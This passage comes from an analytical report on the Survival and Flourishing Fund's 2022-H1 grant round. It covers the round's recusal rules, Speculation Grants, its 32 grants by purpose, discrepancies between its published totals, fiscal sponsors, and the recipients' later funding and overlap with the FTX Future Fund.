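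Being too close to a Recommender can also cost an applicant money. The former Recommender had friends at Lightcone Infrastructure and so could not fund it. They believed the recusal had cost Lightcone a fair amount, though they came to see it as right. Another Recommender can make up the loss. In 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sat on the main panel. The institute received only $46,000 from that panel but $1.56 million from the Freedom Track. SFF did not publish the conflicts of interest for 2022.

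The former Recommender suggested saving time by paying assistants to investigate every applicant in advance and check facts during the round. Recommenders might then give too much weight to whatever an assistant can easily find out.

SFF guarantees evaluation only to applicants that have received a Speculation Grant, a rule already in force in 2024. Many of these grants seem to do little more than secure an evaluation, since about half of the 80 organisations that SFF listed in 2024 had received exactly $10,000 or $20,000. The rule spares Recommenders some hopeless applications, but an unknown organisation now has to persuade a Speculator before it can be sure of reaching the Recommenders. It also gives SFF's managers more control over which applications are evaluated. Habryka complained to Chen in 2026 that SFF had blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations, which affected about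 25 of them.

In 2024 SFF added separate tracks to bring in Recommenders with other priorities. Three look especially for work on freedom and three for work on fairness, alongside six in the main track. In practice, they fund a wide range of work. In 2025 the Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. A more varied panel is more likely to include someone who understands an unfamiliar applicant, but also someone who will fund a bad one.

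Habryka wanted to go further with a new platform. He told Chen that Recommenders should specialise, and that teams could serve as Recommenders too. He also found SFF's application form needlessly confusing and its yearly round too slow. He planned to start with about $10 million, in August 2026 if possible, and then hold a round every quarter. At the time of the interview, he was still writing the plan for potential funders. It kept the rule that each Recommender ranks applicants separately, so one enthusiastic Recommender could still be enough to get an applicant funded.

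## What the round funded and what became of it

The funder of SFF-2022-H1 was mainly concerned about AI, but only about a third of the round's money went to groups working mainly on AI safety. Most of the rest went to policy work, forecasting, science and projects linked to effective altruism. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $1,274,000, with a median of $206,000. The four largest made up 39 per cent of the total.

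### The 32 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not sort its grants by purpose, so the groups below are this report's own. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. Where a Speculation Grant was larger than the recommendation, the table gives the Speculation Grant, because the recipient kept that amount.

| Purpose | Recipients | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Redwood Research 1,274; Language Model Safety Fund 582; Alignment in Complex Systems 425; ALTER 400; Median Group 250; AIES 2022 conference 38 | 2,969 | 34% |
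| Forecasting and reasoning | Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute 461; Social Science Prediction Platform 346; Manifold Markets 343; Laboratory for Social Minds 244; Goodly Institute 75 | 1,469 | 17% |
| Policy and catastrophic risk in general | Alpenglow Group 908; Simon Institute 381; Existential Risk Observatory 44; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 15 | 1,348 | 15% |
| Science and technology | Topos Institute 397; Convergent Research 389; Foresight Institute 80; Good Science Project 70 | 936 | 11% |
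| Effective altruism and giving | Nonlinear 599; Rethink Priorities 150; Generation Pledge 70 | 819 | 9% |
| Biosecurity | 1Day Sooner 500; RADVAC 13 | 513 | 6% |
| Other social causes | Charter Cities Institute 261; Earth Law Center 100; Sentience Institute 50 | 411 | 5% |
| Unclear | Consequence Foundries 168; Cave Exploration Society 20 | 188 | 2% |
| Schools | MSSM Foundation 30; AddisCoder 30; MISE Foundation 10 | 70 | 1% |

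Several of these could go in another row. ALTER, an Israeli research and advocacy group, works on biological risks as well as AI. Median Group had worked on AI forecasting, among other things. The Topos Institute's mathematics counts as AI safety work only if one expects it to help make AI safe. Nonlinear supported AI safety projects alongside other work, and Alpenglow's policy work also covered AI.

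The share of the money that went to AI depends heavily on how the grants are classified. Redwood, the Language Model Safety Fund, Alignment in Complex Systems and the AIES conference on AI ethics account for 27 per cent. Adding all five doubtful cases brings the figure to 56 per cent.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that does applied research on aligning AI with human interests, received the largest grant. Alpenglow Group, a British think tank, is now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, which lists its subjects as AI, biosecurity and climate change. It helps governments and other institutions prepare for extreme risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's notice of a later grant, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*.

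Nonlinear received the third-largest grant. Its work included a library of audio recordings about major world problems and a fund that paid for equipment and support staff. The Language Model Safety Fund was a research project led by Ethan Perez, who planned to hire and supervise four engineers to study misalignment in language models.

1Day Sooner campaigns for better preparation against pandemics. It is best known for supporting challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines and treatments. It received nearly all of the biosecurity money. The remaining $13,000 went to the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RADVAC), which developed an open-source Covid vaccine.

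Two frequent recipients, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, got nothing in this round. In the next round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1 million for Lightcone and $450,000 for the Center.

### Three totals for one round

The recommendations add up to $8,588,000, or $8,723,000 with the five larger Speculation Grants. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the amount distributed at $8.063 million, which is $660,000 less than the higher total.

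Without the $75,000 for 1Day Sooner, the round's $735,000 in Speculation Grants comes to exactly $660,000:

$8,723,000 − ($735,000 − $75,000) = $8,063,000

SFF has not explained its figure, so this is only an arithmetical match. A plausible explanation is that SFF counted the money still to be paid when the round ended and forgot to deduct 1Day Sooner's advance. Both 2021 rounds fit this explanation. SFF had not yet recruited its Speculators, and its announced totals of $9.756 million and $9.609 million equal the sums of the listed grants to the dollar.

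All three totals may understate what the round cost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists $970,000 in Speculation Grants to eleven organisations that are not among the 32, including $30,000 for a mathematics circle in Eugene, Oregon. It doesn't link these advances to particular rounds, but some probably went to applicants in this round that then got nothing from the Recommenders.

### Who received the money

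SFF lists a receiving charity beside each recipient. About half of the 32 recipients relied on a separate organisation to take the money for them. Manifold Markets, for example, is a company that runs prediction markets, where users bet play money on future events. Its $343,000 went to Rethink Charity for "general support of Manifold Markets". The receiving charity has to make sure the money serves a charitable purpose. By 2023 Manifold had its own charity, Manifold for Charity, which received Manifold's next SFF grant.

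Adding up grants by receiving charity is misleading because some charities received money meant for other organizations. The British and American arms of the Centre for Effective Altruism received $1,289,000 for Alpenglow and the Simon Institute. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation received $389,000 for Convergent Research, which sets up teams to tackle specific scientific bottlenecks.

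The column also shows which projects shared a sponsor. Rethink Charity and its American arm handled a combined $942,000 for Manifold and Nonlinear. Sponsors commonly keep a small percentage for administration, so a project may have had slightly less than the listed amount to spend.

### The recipients since 2022

Fourteen of the 32 recipients, which received about two thirds of the round's money, have since received further S-Process grants under their own or a later name. Six of the 14 were funded again in the main round of 2026: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, FAR.AI (the apparent successor to the Language Model Safety Fund), Alignment in Complex Systems, the Topos Institute, the Simon Institute and the Foresight Institute. The other 18 may not have applied again, so their lack of further grants is weak evidence about the quality of their work.

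The table follows seven recipients through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later rounds. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and include matching pledges and contributions from Funders other than Tallinn.

| Recipient | 2022-H1 | 2022-H2 and 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 1,274 | 1,098 | – | – | – |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 908 | 829 | 1,083 | 565 | 1,082 |
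| Nonlinear | 599 | – | – | – | – |
| Language Model Safety Fund, later FAR.AI | 582 | 4,079 | 383 | 919 | 875 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems | 425 | 58 | 64 | 706 | 1,580 |
| Manifold Markets | 343 | 1,241 | – | – | – |
| Foresight Institute | 80 | – | 51 | 175 | 1,113 |

The Language Model Safety Fund was almost certainly renamed the Fund for Alignment Research or absorbed into it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists a grant of $425,800 to the Language Model Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advised Good Ventures, describes a grant of the same size, for the same project and in almost the same words, to the "Fund for Alignment Research". SFF's next round included a grant to a Fund for Alignment Research, paid to FAR AI, Inc.

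FAR.AI has grown far beyond the plan for four engineers. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported more than $30 million in funding commitments for 2025 and plans to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30. It lists as an achievement its finding that even superhuman AI systems can have serious weaknesses that adversaries can exploit. This is the organisation's own account, and the 2022 grant deserves only a small part of the credit for what came later.

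The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has had the steadiest support. It had already received about $1.9 million from Tallinn through the two rounds of 2021, and it has appeared in every year's results since. In 2023 most of its money came from the Future of Life Institute, which took part as a Funder and gave $769,000, while Tallinn gave $60,000. In 2026 about 60 per cent of its award was a matching pledge.

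Funding for Alignment in Complex Systems, a research group hosted by the Czech association Epistea, varied much more. It received $425,000 in 2022, then only $58,000 and $64,000 in its next two awards, and $1.58 million in 2026. A group that had planned its staffing around the first grant would have needed other donors during the years of smaller awards.

The Foresight Institute's grants show why one panel's ratings shouldn't be treated as final. The 2022 panel recommended far less than the institute's Speculation Grant, yet the institute's 2026 award exceeded $1.1 million. Its plans may have improved, and the 2026 round had much more money to give, but the 2022 Speculator's enthusiasm now looks less eccentric.

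Later SFF awards to the same organisations mainly show what later panels thought of them, and a familiar organisation may find it easier to get funded again. These awards can't show whether the 2022 money achieved anything, and for most of the 32 recipients, no public evaluation connects the grant to a result.

More than a year after the round, Ben Pace published complaints by former Nonlinear employees about pay and working conditions (*Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, 2023). Woods (2023) replied for the organisation in *Nonlinear's Evidence* that the post relied mostly on two of Nonlinear's 21 employees and contained false and misleading claims. SFF lists no further grants to Nonlinear, but the dispute can't be the whole reason, since two rounds had already passed without one before Pace's post appeared.

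### Other funders and the question of credit

Many of these organisations had another large funder in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened its call for applications on 28 February 2022, the same day as SFF's main deadline. According to its first public update, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

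At least seven of SFF's 32 recipients also had Future Fund support that year. Six appear in *ftx grants*, a copy of the Future Fund's public list, and the seventh, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, appears in the Future Fund's update. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | SFF-2022-H1 | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Markets | 343 | 1,500 |
| Simon Institute | 381 | 820 |
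| Rethink Priorities | 150 | 700 |
| ALTER | 400 | 520 |
| 1Day Sooner | 500 | 350 |
| Nonlinear | 599 | 250 |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | 461 | 200 |
| Total | 2,834 | 4,340 |

The purposes did not always overlap. The Future Fund paid the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute to develop Squiggle, a programming language for estimates that involve uncertainty, while SFF gave it general support. One of ALTER's two Future Fund grants paid a mathematician to work on a particular approach to AI safety. Manifold received $1 million of its money as an investment in the company, so the donor might hope to get it back.

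Even so, the overlap matters for the S-Process, whose simulation tracks only money allocated within the round. Suppose a Recommender thought the Simon Institute could use up to $1 million and left the curve straight. Once the institute had $820,000 from the Future Fund, the next dollar would be worth only 18 per cent as much as the first. The software would still start at the top of the curve unless the Recommender lowered the curve by hand. SFF asked applicants about their other supporters, but the two funds were deciding on grants in the same months, so the Recommenders could easily have missed a grant that was still being arranged.

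It also makes it hard to say how much credit SFF deserves. Manifold received at least $1.84 million from the two funds, about a fifth of it from SFF. If the Future Fund would have made up the difference, SFF's grant mainly saved that fund money, but if Manifold would have hired fewer people, SFF can reasonably claim credit for the extra work. The published amounts don't show which happened.

The Future Fund's figures are commitments, and after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, recipients may not have received all the money or been able to keep it. SFF's grants could therefore have ended up more valuable than expected in June, particularly to groups that had budgeted for money from both funds.

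Redwood Research relied mainly on Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 it had received more than $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from SFF, according to the EA Forum. SFF's grant, its largest of the round, was about 12 per cent of that total. Open Philanthropy followed its 2021 support with $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood would probably have existed at a similar size without Tallinn's money, though having a second major donor may have given it some independence from Open Philanthropy.

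SFF has a stronger claim to credit for the Language Model Safety Fund. Its $582,000 was more than both Open Philanthropy's first grant of $425,800 and the $463,693 that Open Philanthropy later gave for the same line of research. SFF's share of the credit may have shrunk as FAR.AI attracted other donors. By 2025, SFF's award of up to $919,000 was at most about 3 per cent of FAR.AI's new commitments.

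### How later rounds compare

SFF's main round of 2026 was $63.64 million, more than seven times the size of SFF-2022-H1. But SFF ran a second round in 2022 that distributed about $10 million, so the 2026 round was closer to three and a half times the total for 2022.

Much of the latest growth came from Dustin Moskovitz. SFF's list attributes roughly $29 million of the 2026 awards to him and $34 million to Tallinn, including about $9 million in matching pledges. Tallinn's part was about the same as the whole 2025 round, in which he was the only Funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts that round at $34.92 million.

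Grants have become larger and more numerous. The 2026 list has about 115 entries averaging roughly $550,000, compared with an average of about $273,000 in the first half of 2022.

The mix has changed even more. A rough sorting of SFF's 2025 list puts about 85 per cent of the money in AI work, well above the highest estimate for SFF-2022-H1. Biosecurity kept a similar share, at about 7 per cent, so AI's gain came mostly from the shares of other areas. Some of the shift may have come from organisations that moved towards AI themselves.

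Other causes still get funding. In 2026 two groups working to extend human life, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, were awarded about $2.1 million between them, about 90 per cent of it from Moskovitz.
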